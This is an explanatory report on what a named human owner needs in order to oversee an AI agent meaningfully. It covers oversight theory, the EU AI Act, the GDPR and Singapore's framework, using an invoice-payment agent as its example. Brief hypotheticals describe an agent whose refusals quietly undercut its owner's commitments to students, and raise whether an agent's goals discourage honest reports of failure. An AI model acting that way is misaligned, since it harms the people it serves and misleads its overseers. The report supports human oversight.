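# What a named human owner must understand to oversee an AI agent meaningfully

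## The named owner's job and what makes oversight meaningful

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools such as files, web browsers, email or payment systems. Organisations that run agents increasingly assign each one a named owner, a person who oversees it and answers for what it does. This copies ordinary management, in which somebody answers for every employee and every budget. It also puts the owner in an odd position, because she answers for actions she did not take, may never have seen and perhaps could not have stopped.

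An employer might make a finance manager the named owner of an agent in the accounts department. The agent reads supplier invoices, matches each one to a purchase order and queues the payment. It does this all day while she does the rest of her job. If it pays a fraudster, people will ask her to explain.

### What an agent is

Most current agents are language models with added components. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, lists an agent's components as a model that plans, written instructions, a memory, tools for acting on other systems, and protocols for communicating with those tools and with other agents. It separates an agent's action-space, which is the range of actions it has permission to take, from its autonomy, which is how far it can decide for itself when and how to act. An invoice agent that can only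 read the ledger and draft a list has a small action-space. Its action-space grows if it gets write access to the payment system, even if its instructions still tie it to a fixed matching procedure. Its autonomy grows if it is instructed to use its judgement about an invoice that is three per cent over the order.

Overseeing an agent differs from overseeing older kinds of AI. The overseer of a scoring model, such as one that rates credit risk, checks whether a single output is right. A chatbot is harder to check because a long answer may have no single correct version to compare it with, but the answer has no effect until a person acts on it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that an agent's overseer faces a mass of intermediate actions that arrive faster than anyone can meaningfully review them, and some of those actions already change files,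 accounts or data. By the time the finance manager sees a line in the payment queue, the agent has opened an attachment, read off an amount, picked an order and accepted a small mismatch. The line can look correct even if the agent made an error at one of those steps.

### Why one person's name, and which person

Many people share responsibility for an agent: the company that trained the model, the vendor that built the product, the staff who set it up and the staff who use it. IMDA warns that this can leave accountability unclear. The obvious remedy is to name an owner. Singapore's government announced plans in June 2026 for a registry of agents used by its public officers, with the aim of "better visibility and security", according to The Star's *Singapore to create a registry of AI agents for 150,000 public officers* (2026). The registry will track who owns each agent and what it does,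 according to GovInsider's *Singapore gears up to scale public sector's use of AI agents*. Fon (2026), in *AI agents must be as accountable as human workers*, compares it to a staff register, which connects an employee's action to a human who can answer for it. Fon works for a company that sells identity management and so has a commercial interest in the idea, but the comparison is fair as far as it goes. A register identifies whom to contact about an agent, but doesn't ensure that this person can do anything about a problem.

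According to Microsoft's documentation, Entra Agent ID, which gives AI agents their own identities on a company network, requires every agent identity to have at least one "sponsor", a business representative who is accountable for the agent's purpose and for whether it should continue to exist. If a user creates an agent through an application and nobody specifies a sponsor, the software enters that user automatically. A group can also be the sponsor. An organisation can therefore meet the requirement with a sponsor who never considered the job, or without naming any individual.

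Part of the problem is that people use "owner" for several jobs. The user gives the agent its tasks. In the finance example, this might be an accounts clerk who tells it to process the morning's post. The named owner answers for the agent as a whole, including its purpose, its limits and the decision to keep it running. A reviewer checks particular outputs, for instance by comparing a sample of queued payments with the original invoices, and may do this well without any power to change what the agent can do. The executive, here the chief financial officer, answers for the business area. IMDA makes people at that level responsible for deciding which uses to permit and what data agents may reach, and gives users simpler duties such as attending training and reporting faults.

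Microsoft uses the word "owner" differently. Its owner is a technical administrator who handles configuration and credentials, and the role is optional. In Microsoft's terms, the finance manager would be a sponsor. She could disable the agent, but she could not change its settings and would need someone else to switch it back on.

One person often holds two or more of these roles. When an agent stops to ask its user for approval, the user becomes an overseer, as Mitchell and colleagues note, and has to do her own work while judging whether each step is safe. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in this position for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. All of them used coding agents at work at least weekly. Their oversight went well beyond reviewing finished work and included setting constraints before the agent started, planning with it and watching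 it run. Twelve of the developers worked for one large technology company, and software developers are better placed than most people to understand an agent, so the interviews probably show oversight under favourable conditions.

### Four conditions on the person

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) offers the most usable account of what the finance manager needs to do this job rather than merely hold it. It was written by a team of computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and psychologists to define the "effective" oversight that Article 14 of the EU AI Act demands for high-risk systems. They reason that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, so an overseer is effective if and only if she meets the four conditions that reducing a risk requires.

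**Causal power** means that the overseer can create a "sufficient causal connection" between her actions and the system or its effects, especially the risk. Watching alone does not give her this power, and neither do what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work. Suppose the finance manager sees that a supplier's bank details changed two days ago, suspects fraud and clicks "hold", but the hold only puts a flag on her own screen and the bank transfer still goes out at five o'clock. She lacks causal power, even though she is alert, well informed and well-meaning.

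**Epistemic access** means knowing enough about one's decision situation to achieve the purpose of oversight, even if that knowledge is imperfect. It covers what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are available and what each would bring about. Suppose the manager has a working way to hold payments, has time to review them and wants to catch fraud, but her screen shows only the word "matched" beside each invoice. She can't see that the agent matched the supplier name and order number but never compared bank details, so she has no reason to hold a payment.

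**Self-control** here means more than it does in everyday use. The overseer must be able to decide on any course of action open to her and then follow through. Exhaustion or boredom can remove this ability. Sterz and colleagues describe someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. In the invoice case, the manager notices the changed bank details, knows what they suggest and means to hold the payment. But it is the last night of the quarter and she has been working for fourteen hours, and she confirms the whole batch out of habit. In practice, a tired overseer usually fails to notice the problem in the first place, and Sterz and colleagues accept that losing self-control often means losing epistemic access too. Automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on what an automated system produces, weakens both.

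An overseer has **fitting intentions** if they intend to reduce risks while giving proper weight to other people's interests. Someone with ill intent fails this condition, but so can a decent employee with conflicting duties. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a human resources manager who must both keep a hiring system fair and invite only the strongest candidates. Similarly, the finance manager might have a bonus that depends on paying suppliers within thirty days. She sees the suspicious payment, is alert and able to stop it, but lets it through because a hold would hurt the month's figures.

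If read strictly, the definition makes success almost automatic, because a person who knows of a risk and its remedy, can apply the remedy and wants to will generally do so. The difficulty is in deciding what counts as "sufficient". Sterz and colleagues leave the word vague on purpose, since a factory robot and a university admissions tool call for different amounts of knowledge and power. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and do not try to settle how much is enough. The four conditions are therefore more useful for diagnosing why an owner failed than for certifying in advance that she will not fail.

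Sterz and colleagues hold that moral responsibility requires causal power, epistemic access and self-control, and they define an effective overseer as someone who is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. If they are right, an employer cannot make the finance manager morally responsible for a payment just by entering her name beside the agent in a register. It must also give her the means to meet those three conditions. Otherwise it has made her what critics call a moral crumple zone, a person who absorbs the blame for a system she barely controlled. She might still be answerable in law or under her contract, since Sterz and colleagues add that their account is no template for legal responsibility.

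In an experiment that ended in a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than overseers who had one. This is evidence about how responsible people feel, not about whether a real choice makes them better at preventing crashes. But an owner who suspects that her decisions change nothing has little reason to study the agent closely.

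### Tracking and tracing

An older account, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), starts from the machine and the people around it. The paper is about weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. Governments broadly agreed that such weapons should stay under "meaningful human control", but nobody could say in detail what that meant. Having a human in the loop was not enough, since the human might only press a button when a light comes on. The paper borrows from the philosophy of free will, where one influential theory holds that people control an action when it comes from a decision process that responds to reasons and that they have taken on as their own. It extends that process to include machines and arrives at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

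The tracking condition requires that the system demonstrably respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software lie between the person and the effect. A system passes this test if it would have behaved differently had the reasons or the facts been different. One example of failure is an image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies. It appeared to perform well, but someone worked out that it was detecting the snow in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

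The invoice agent can have the same defect. The manager's reason for paying an invoice is that the goods arrived, but suppose the agent queues any invoice with a valid order number. For months, every invoice with a valid number is for goods that arrived, so every payment is correct. Then a supplier bills twice against one order, and the agent queues both invoices. Tracking was failing during the months when every payment was correct, too, because a missing delivery would never have changed what the agent did. Even if the manager understood this weakness and accepted that she would answer for it, the agent still would not respond to deliveries.

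An agent can also have a good reason for each decision and still neglect its owner's larger commitments. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine an agent that manages the correspondence of a research-group leader. It declines each meeting for a sound immediate reason, such as a taken slot or a peripheral topic. Over a week the refusals fall mostly on students, who tend to ask at short notice, even though the leader cares a great deal about supervising students. Checking the refusals one at a time would not reveal this pattern. Baum and colleagues call the immediate considerations proximal reasons and the standing commitments distal reasons. They argue that the overseer has to spell out the distal reasons before the agent starts work and revise them after inspecting what it did.

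The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp has argued that a system under meaningful control must follow the reasons that really count for or against an action, regardless of what its operator cares about. He then raised the objection that if such reasons apply to everyone alike, following them cannot single out anyone as the responsible person. Baum and colleagues reply that the relevant reasons attach to roles. The finance manager, for example, has a duty to check that goods arrived before paying for them because of the post she holds. This reply seems sound for her, but it helps much less with an employee whom the software entered as sponsor because he happened to click "create", since he may hold no post that carries the relevant duties.

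The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately blame her for those effects, given her role. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this fails when one person has the first kind of understanding and another has the second. Programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, while commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

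An invoice agent could fail in the same way while responding properly to deliveries, prices and bank details. Say the vendor's engineers know that the agent depends on the current layout of the delivery records, but they regard payments as the customer's responsibility. The finance manager knows she is responsible for payments but has never heard about the layout. The agent works at first. When the company changes its records system in the spring, the finance manager will not know that the change could break the agent, and the engineers will not think it is their place to worry about it.

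Tracing also covers earlier decisions. Before relying on an automatic collision-avoidance system, a pilot should check whether the cockpit will let him do what he ought to do, or have someone check it for him. If he could have checked and did not, he may be responsible for a later collision even if he was powerless to prevent it when it happened. If engineers or inspectors failed him, the responsibility traces to them. A named owner should make the equivalent check when she accepts the role, and the designers owe her a system she can realistically inspect.

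Tracking and tracing apply to the system as a whole, and tracing requires only that some human satisfy it. An engineer at the vendor could do so while the named owner contributed nothing to oversight. The conditions also don't guarantee good conduct. On this account, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is in control of it. Sterz and colleagues' conditions close both gaps because they apply to a particular person and include her intentions. Tracking adds attention to the agent's behaviour in the cases the owner never looks at. It is also harder to apply, and *Meaningful human control* (2021) observed that general properties for putting tracking and tracing into practice had yet to be specified.

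### What the owner therefore needs

In workplace terms, the finance manager needs knowledge, tools, authority, and enough time and attention. Knowledge corresponds to epistemic access and tracing. She has to understand where this agent tends to go wrong and know enough about accounts to recognise a bad invoice. She also needs tools, because however much she knows, she can't see a bank detail that the screen leaves out. These tools include a usable trace (the record of the agent's steps, stated reasons and results) and a hold that stops the payment.

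The owner's causal power inside an organisation depends on her authority, since a working hold is of little use if she isn't allowed to use it. She needs to be able to halt payments on the last day of the quarter without asking the chief financial officer, and to have the agent's limits changed when its behaviour departs from the reasons it ought to follow. She also needs time to pay attention, which is a requirement of self-control but supports the other conditions too. Sterz and colleagues note that an overseer with only a few seconds to react may lack sufficient knowledge, and that one with only a split second to override the system also has no causal power.

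Fitting intentions are the remaining condition, and an employer cannot supply them. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that satisfying, motivating work makes good intentions more likely, but concedes that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly. The employer can at least remove the conflicts it created. For example, a finance manager whose bonus depends on a doubtful payment going through will be tempted to allow it, even if she has excellent training, a clear screen, full authority and enough time.

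## What the law requires of the person assigned

Giving a named owner the knowledge, tools, authority and time she needs costs money, and some employers will do it only if the law requires it. The most detailed law on the subject is the European Union's AI Act, which applies mainly to two kinds of organisation, providers and deployers. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke, defines both. A provider is anyone who develops an AI system and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name. A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. In the invoice example, the software vendor is the provider and the finance manager's employer is the deployer.

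The Act's oversight rules give the finance manager no duties of her own. They oblige the vendor and her employer to enable her to oversee the agent. These obligations cover only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which an ordinary invoice agent probably is not. The rules are still worth applying to it as a thought experiment, because they spell out what an overseer should be able to do.

### What the vendor owes and what the employer owes

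Article 14 requires the vendor, which it calls the provider, to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use (European Commission, *Article 14*, online copy of the provision as it stood on 27 July 2026). This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The list does not include a company's own financial losses, so Article 14 has little to do with the harm that would worry the finance manager most, a payment to a fraudster.

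The provider can build an oversight measure into the product, specify one for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, it might program the agent to hold any payment to a recently changed bank account, or state in the instructions that somebody must phone the supplier before the agent pays. The measures must suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use, so an agent that pays suppliers by itself needs stronger measures than one that drafts a list.

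Paragraph 2 of the European Commission's *Article 26* requires the employer, as deployer, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". For the invoice agent, that would include knowledge of accounts and permission to halt payments. The article does not define support. It could reasonably cover protected time and a technician available by phone, but an employer could also read it more narrowly, since paragraph 3 leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources.

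Other parts of Article 26 are hard to carry out without a capable person in the role. The deployer must monitor the system in line with the vendor's instructions and keep any automatic logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk of the kind the Act covers, it must suspend use and inform the vendor or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. If only the chief financial officer can suspend the agent and he is on a plane when the manager finds the problem, the company can't meet its legal duty to suspend use until he lands.

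The Act refers to the "natural persons" to whom a deployer assigns oversight, and does not use the concept of a named owner. A company could comply by assigning three trained clerks on a rota, none of whom answers for the agent's purpose or budget. It could also name an owner and still break the rule, if that person lacked training or the power to intervene. An employee whom Microsoft's software entered as sponsor by default would meet the standard in Article 26(2) only if they happened to have both. Assigning oversight is also different from assigning liability, which depends on other law.

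Sometimes one company has both sets of duties. An employer that builds its own invoice agent on a general language model and puts it into service under its own name is both provider and deployer. A customer can also become a provider by accident. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) list three ways: putting one's own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying such a system, or changing the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. If the finance department started using the invoice agent to rate its clerks' performance, that would move the agent into the management of workers, one of the Act's high-risk areas. The company might then have to give the manager a system she can oversee, as well as the training to oversee it.

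### The five abilities in Article 14(4)

Article 14(4) lists what the people assigned to oversight must be "enabled" to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The list below applies each point to the finance manager as if her agent were high-risk.

Under point (a), she must be able to properly understand the agent's relevant capacities and limitations, and to monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. She would have to know, for example, that the agent matches order numbers but never checks whether goods arrived, and that it depends on the current layout of the delivery records. Monitoring also requires figures on all payments together, because she couldn't see from any single line in the queue that the share going to newly changed bank accounts had doubled in a week.

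Under point (b), she must be able to remain aware of automation bias. The Act singles out systems that provide information or recommendations for a human decision, and an agent that queues payments for her to confirm fits that description. After four hundred correct payments, she should still know that she is inclined to accept the next one because the agent proposed it. Point (b) does not require her to resist that inclination.

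Point (c) requires that she can interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available. If the screen shows "matched", she has to know whether only the order number agreed or the order, delivery and price all did. A vendor could meet this requirement without much work by making the label clearer and linking to the documents that were compared.

Under point (d), the manager must be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the agent, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Not using it might mean processing one supplier's invoices by hand. Overriding it might mean rejecting a queued payment or correcting the amount. Reversal is harder, because an agent's output can be an action that has already taken effect. Once a bank transfer has reached a fraudster, the vendor's product cannot recover the money, and she depends on the banks. Point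 (d) is therefore much easier to satisfy for a payment agent if the design leaves a delay between the agent's decision and the transfer.

Point (e) is the power to intervene in the agent's operation or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". Suppose the manager stops the agent after it has sent thirty-one of sixty payments but marked all sixty as paid in the ledger. The agent has halted, but twenty-nine suppliers will go unpaid while the ledger shows them as paid. In a safe state, the ledger would match the bank's records, and she would know which payments had gone out.

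Points (a) and (c) are mostly what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, points (d) and (e) are causal power, and point (b) touches on self-control. None of the five points corresponds to fitting intentions or mentions time. A manager with nine hundred payments to confirm in twenty minutes could have all five abilities on paper. Her best legal argument would be that Article 14(1) requires oversight to be effective, or that Article 26(2) requires her employer to support her.

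Article 14(5) adds a rule for remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance, for instance by their faces. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Many finance departments already require two signatures on a large payment, but the Act would not require two people to check an invoice agent's work even if the agent were high-risk.

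### Which agents count as high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product must undergo a third-party safety assessment. It can also be high-risk because its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. The examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include software that sorts job applicants' CVs and credit scoring that can deny a citizen a loan, but not paying a supplier's invoice.

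According to the European Commission, the annex is exhaustive, so an agent doesn't become high-risk just because it handles a lot of money. Some listed uses cover only the assessment of natural persons. The credit-scoring entry, for example, covers an agent that rates consumers' creditworthiness but not one that rates companies from their balance sheets. Sole traders count as natural persons, but under the draft, a system that scores a small business from business data alone is not evaluating a natural person. A lender with many self-employed customers would have to look closely at what data its agent uses.

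Three passages in the draft guidelines, published in May 2026, matter for people who run agents. One covers systems that providers present as broadly applicable. If the provider does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat the system's intended purpose as including them, especially where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising promotes them. Many agents on sale are general office assistants, so the finance manager's agent might be high-risk because of how the vendor advertises it, even though she uses it only to process invoices.

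The European Commission would classify a system made of several parts as a whole if their linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose, and it applies this explicitly to agentic systems. A recruitment agent, for example, might have one component that reads CVs, one that ranks candidates and one that books interviews. A company could not avoid the high-risk classification by arguing that the component that reads CVs only extracts text. A procedural function can stay exempt if it is genuinely separable and does not contribute to outputs that materially influence an individual case.

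In the guidelines, the Commission also rejects the idea that a human overseer can make a system less than high-risk. Classification depends on the system's purpose, which a person in the loop does not change, and the Act requires high-risk systems to have human oversight. The Act exempts listed uses that pose no significant risk, for instance because the system performs a narrow procedural task or merely improves work that a human has already completed. What people do alongside the system can help to show that one of these conditions holds. But the provider cannot qualify for the exemption "simply by adding" a requirement for human involvement, and the exemption is never available for a system that profiles people. Naming an owner for a hiring agent therefore helps a company comply with the rules for high-risk systems, but does not exempt the agent from them.

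These guidelines are non-binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation on them has closed, but no final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026. They cover only classification. The Commission has promised separate guidelines on how to comply with the requirements, and those would matter more to an overseer. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Act's Advisory Forum discussed agents on 16 November as one possible subject for its future work.

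### When the duties start

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. The rules for the uses in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026, and the rules for regulated products a year later. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. One reason was the late arrival of the technical standards companies need to comply, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, updated in October 2026. The amendments did not change the wording of Article 14. An employer that buys a hiring agent today has another year before Article 26 obliges it to assign someone competent to oversee it.

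Some systems will fall outside the duties even after those dates. The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, or to systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The deployer's obligations do not bind a person who uses an agent privately. Systems already on the market before a cut-off date are also exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The Commission's May draft still gave the cut-off as 2 August 2026, the original starting date. The exemption for older systems may not cover agents for long, because vendors often replace the underlying model and a new model could well count as a significant change, though the draft does not settle whether it does.

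### AI literacy, a duty that applies now

The finance manager's employer does have one duty towards her under the Act today, because Article 4 covers AI systems of every risk level. The article concerns AI literacy, which means the skills, knowledge and understanding people need to use AI in an informed way and be aware of its risks. From February 2025, according to CMS's *European Commission clarifies literacy requirements under the AI Act*, it required providers and deployers to ensure a "sufficient level of AI literacy" among employees and others working for them, such as contractors. They had to do so to their best extent, so even the original wording set a level to aim at without requiring them to guarantee it. In May 2025 the Commission published advice on reaching that level. According to the National Law Review's summary, staff should understand what AI is, how it works, which systems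 their organisation uses and what the dangers are, and the organisation should consider what they need to know about each system's risks.

The Digital Omnibus replaced this with a duty of effort. Under the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 4*, providers and deployers must take measures "to support the development of AI literacy". They must still consider their staff's knowledge and experience, the context in which the system will be used, and the people it affects. A new sentence clarifies that they need not guarantee any specific level of literacy for any individual.

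The change matters most for the sort of person who becomes a named owner. Suppose the finance manager attends a sensible two-hour course and comes away believing that "matched" means the goods have arrived. Under the old wording, somebody could have argued that she didn't understand enough for the job. Now her employer can point to the course and to the sentence about individuals. Article 4 does not require anyone to check whether such courses teach people to oversee an agent.

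However, the new sentence applies only to "this obligation", so it does not weaken Article 26(2). Once the high-risk rules start, an employer that uses a hiring agent will need an overseer with the necessary competence, and general support for staff literacy will not be a substitute. The owner of an invoice agent gets no such protection, either now or in December 2027. Under the AI Act, her employer can leave her with an agent she does not understand, provided the employer has taken suitable measures to support her learning.

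### Is awareness of automation bias enough?

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that point (b) of Article 14(4) is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. They think the legislators put the duty in the wrong place and made it too weak.

Their argument about where automation bias arises starts from its causes. Psychologists have linked it to the design of the screen and the information on it, tiredness, conscientiousness, training, workload, the complexity of the task, the social environment and whether the person has to account for the outcome. The vendor controls the screen and the instructions, but the manager's employer decides how many payments she must confirm on the last night of the quarter. The over-reliance happens at the deployer's premises, in conditions that the deployer largely sets. Yet Article 14(4)(b) gives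 the duty to enable awareness of the bias to the provider alone, and Article 26 does not mention automation bias.

Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that courts could close part of this gap without an amendment to the Act. Article 26(2) requires competence, training and support, and Article 14 treats automation bias as relevant to oversight. A court could read the two together to require deployers to enable awareness of that bias too, as far as they control its causes. This reading is plausible, but no court has to adopt it, and a company planning its staffing would be unwise to treat the point as settled either way.

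The objection about weakness is that a person can be aware of a bias and still have it. A provider might treat point (b) as a notification duty and add a warning that users sometimes trust AI too much. But some of the most promising remedies don't depend on awareness. If the employer halved the number of payments the manager had to confirm, she might examine each one more carefully without becoming any more aware of her bias. Laux and Ruschemeier would therefore interpret Article 14 as requiring measures that make the bias less likely, because the article demands effective oversight. Their interpretation is harder to defend because the wording of point (b) is only "to remain aware".

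A breach would also be hard to prove. Awareness is a state of mind, and one bad decision isn't proof of bias. If the manager confirms a fraudulent payment, she may have trusted the agent too much, or she may have examined the invoice carefully and been deceived by a good forgery. Telling the two apart usually requires evidence from many decisions, and re-creating her working conditions in an experiment would be expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who might look at the timestamps on her approvals. Forty confirmations in forty seconds would suggest that she hadn't examined the invoices.

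For some systems, there is also no agreement on what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring tool whose provider treats selection as fair if every group's success rate is at least 80 per cent of the best group's rate. The tool invites four of ten men and three of ten women. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, so the result fails the provider's test. But with so few candidates, an overseer could reasonably judge the process fair, and discrimination law does not bind her to the provider's formula. It would therefore be hard to show that she deferred too much to the machine. Invoices are easier to judge because whether the goods arrived is a matter of fact.

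Legislators had reason to be cautious, because researchers still disagree about what causes automation bias in work with AI and how to correct it. People also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice because it came from an algorithm. A vendor under strong pressure to prevent over-reliance might fill the screen with warnings, and the manager might then hold so many valid payments that suppliers stopped delivering. A duty to reduce automation bias would also need a way to count these false alarms. Even so, these difficulties seem a better argument for testing whether oversight works than for requiring only awareness of the bias.

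Laux and Ruschemeier propose that harmonised standards should refer to the current state of research. The EU's standards bodies write these technical specifications at the Commission's request, and a company that follows one is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. Laux and Ruschemeier also mention testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias as a possible gold standard, though they doubt that legislators would impose the cost on everyone.

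So far there is no harmonised standard on human oversight. The first harmonised standard under the Act appeared in October 2026 and covers quality management, and the European Parliament listed the rest as still in development. A draft on oversight, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), in the edition published by Germany's standards body, DIN, has headings on awareness of automation bias, testing for it, overload, the time available for a reaction, training material, and the transition to a safe state. Public comment closed on 7 October, and DIN still listed the document as a draft in November. It is meant primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. If it keeps that focus, the employer who decides how many payments the manager must confirm will still get less guidance than the vendor who designs her screen.

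### The test in data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions about individuals that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with safeguards, or made with the individual's consent. The restriction does not apply if a human is meaningfully involved, because the decision is then no longer solely automated. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to put a person at the end of the process, and regulators have had to specify when that person's involvement is meaningful.

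The usual test for human involvement comes from guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018. The involvement must be more than a token gesture. It must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, who should consider all the relevant data. The test resembles Article 26(2) of the AI Act but is tied to an actual decision. An employee who could in principle reject the system's proposals but routinely applies them without influencing the result does not meet it.

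The Court of Justice went further in December 2023 in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA had scored how likely a person was to repay a loan, and a bank refused the loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Laux and Ruschemeier read the ruling as covering even some cases where the responsible person at the bank has real power to decide otherwise, because the test is whether the automated result was decisive. They conclude that a company could fully comply with Articles 14(4)(b) and 26(2) of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR.

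The invoice agent will seldom raise the issue, since most of its suppliers are companies. But suppose the employer also has the agent recommend which self-employed contractors to drop, and the finance manager accepts every recommendation for a year. Losing a main customer could well affect a person significantly. The manager has the authority to keep a contractor and knows enough to judge, so she seems to pass the regulators' test on paper. But her record suggests that the agent's recommendation decided every case. The employer would have a much stronger case if it could show that she examined the contractors' work herself and sometimes disagreed with the agent.

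For a named owner, this standard is in some ways more demanding than the AI Act's, because it depends on what happened in the decision, and appointing a qualified person is not enough to meet it. It is also much narrower, because it protects the individuals whom decisions affect and does not help an owner who wants better tools for overseeing payments between companies.

### Singapore's voluntary framework

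Unlike both European laws, IMDA's 2026 framework is voluntary and written for agents. It also does not depend on a list of high-risk uses, so it applies to the invoice agent as readily as to a hiring agent. It recommends that organisations assess and limit an agent's risks before using it, make humans meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place, and help users act responsibly.

On accountability, it recommends dividing responsibilities clearly within the organisation and between the organisation and its vendors. It also recommends deciding in advance where an agent must stop for human approval, especially before high-stakes or irreversible actions. A bank transfer is hard to reverse, so the finance manager's employer would have good reason to require approval just before the payment goes out. Article 14(4) would let the manager override and stop the agent, but it does not specify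 when she should be asked for approval.

The framework treats automation bias as a problem for the organisation that runs the agent. It recommends training overseers to recognise common failures and regularly auditing whether their oversight is effective. This is closer to what Laux and Ruschemeier want than the duty in Article 14(4)(b), and it gives the work to the employer, who controls the manager's workload. But an employer in Singapore that skips the audits breaks no rule in the framework, and the manager cannot use the framework to insist on them.

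## What the owner must know, and what training can teach

Article 4 obliges the finance manager's employer to support her AI literacy but sets no syllabus. *AI literacy*, non-binding guidance from Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, a regulator, suggests building one in three stages. Staff first learn the basics of data and AI, then the technology, risks and legal position of the systems their organisation uses, and finally whatever their own role requires. Most of what a named owner needs belongs to the last stage, for which the guidance gives almost no detail. The regulator warns that a lack of AI literacy can amount to a breach of the duty of care, particularly if harm follows, so an employer has some reason to work out that stage properly.

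An owner needs to know about the work, the agent and the setting. She should be able to answer the questions below without the agent's help, because she also has to check its account of its own work.

### The work

- What has to be true before the company pays an invoice, and which document proves each point?
- What does an ordinary week look like, in number of payments, typical amounts and changed bank accounts?
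- Which mistakes can the company undo, and until when?
- Which mistakes cost the most?

Most invoices should be paid only if the goods have arrived, the price matches the order, nobody has already paid, and the bank account belongs to the supplier, none of which can be confirmed from the invoice alone.

The most common mistake is often not the most expensive. Suppose that out of 10,000 invoices, the agent books 200 to the wrong department and pays one to a forged bank account. At £5 each, the booking errors would cost £1,000 to correct. The payment to the forged account might cost £60,000. An owner who judged the agent by its number of errors would spend nearly all her effort on the bookings.

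Knowledge of the work also gives some protection against bad AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which radiologists rated mammograms with a category suggested by a supposed AI. When the suggestion was right, both very experienced and inexperienced radiologists rated around 80 per cent correctly. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8 per cent among the inexperienced and 45.5 per cent among the very experienced, so experience reduced the harm but accuracy still fell a long way. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, found that the odds of automation bias among the more senior trainees were about a tenth of those among the juniors, though the exact size of the effect is doubtful with so few people.

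### The agent

- Which steps does it perform reliably, and how does anyone know?
- How does it fail, and what would each failure look like on her screen?
- What can it read, change and send, and which other agents use its output?
- What do its instructions tell it to achieve, and would an honest report of failure count against that?
- Who tells her when the vendor changes the model, and what does she check again?

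A single accuracy figure for the whole agent doesn't answer the first question, because the agent might read amounts from typed invoices almost perfectly and struggle with scanned delivery notes. The owner also needs to know how the agent was tested, since a vendor's demonstration on tidy sample documents is weaker evidence than a trial on two hundred of the company's own invoices, including crumpled ones.

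An owner can easily underestimate an agent's reach. If the agent can send email, it can tell one supplier what another charges. If a second agent uses the first agent's "matched" labels to update stock records, a false match makes the stock count wrong, and someone in the warehouse may notice the error rather than the owner.

### The setting

- Who loses if the agent pays wrongly, and who loses if it wrongly holds a payment?
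- Which rules cover the payment, the supplier's data and the use of the agent?
- Whom must she tell when something goes wrong, and how soon?

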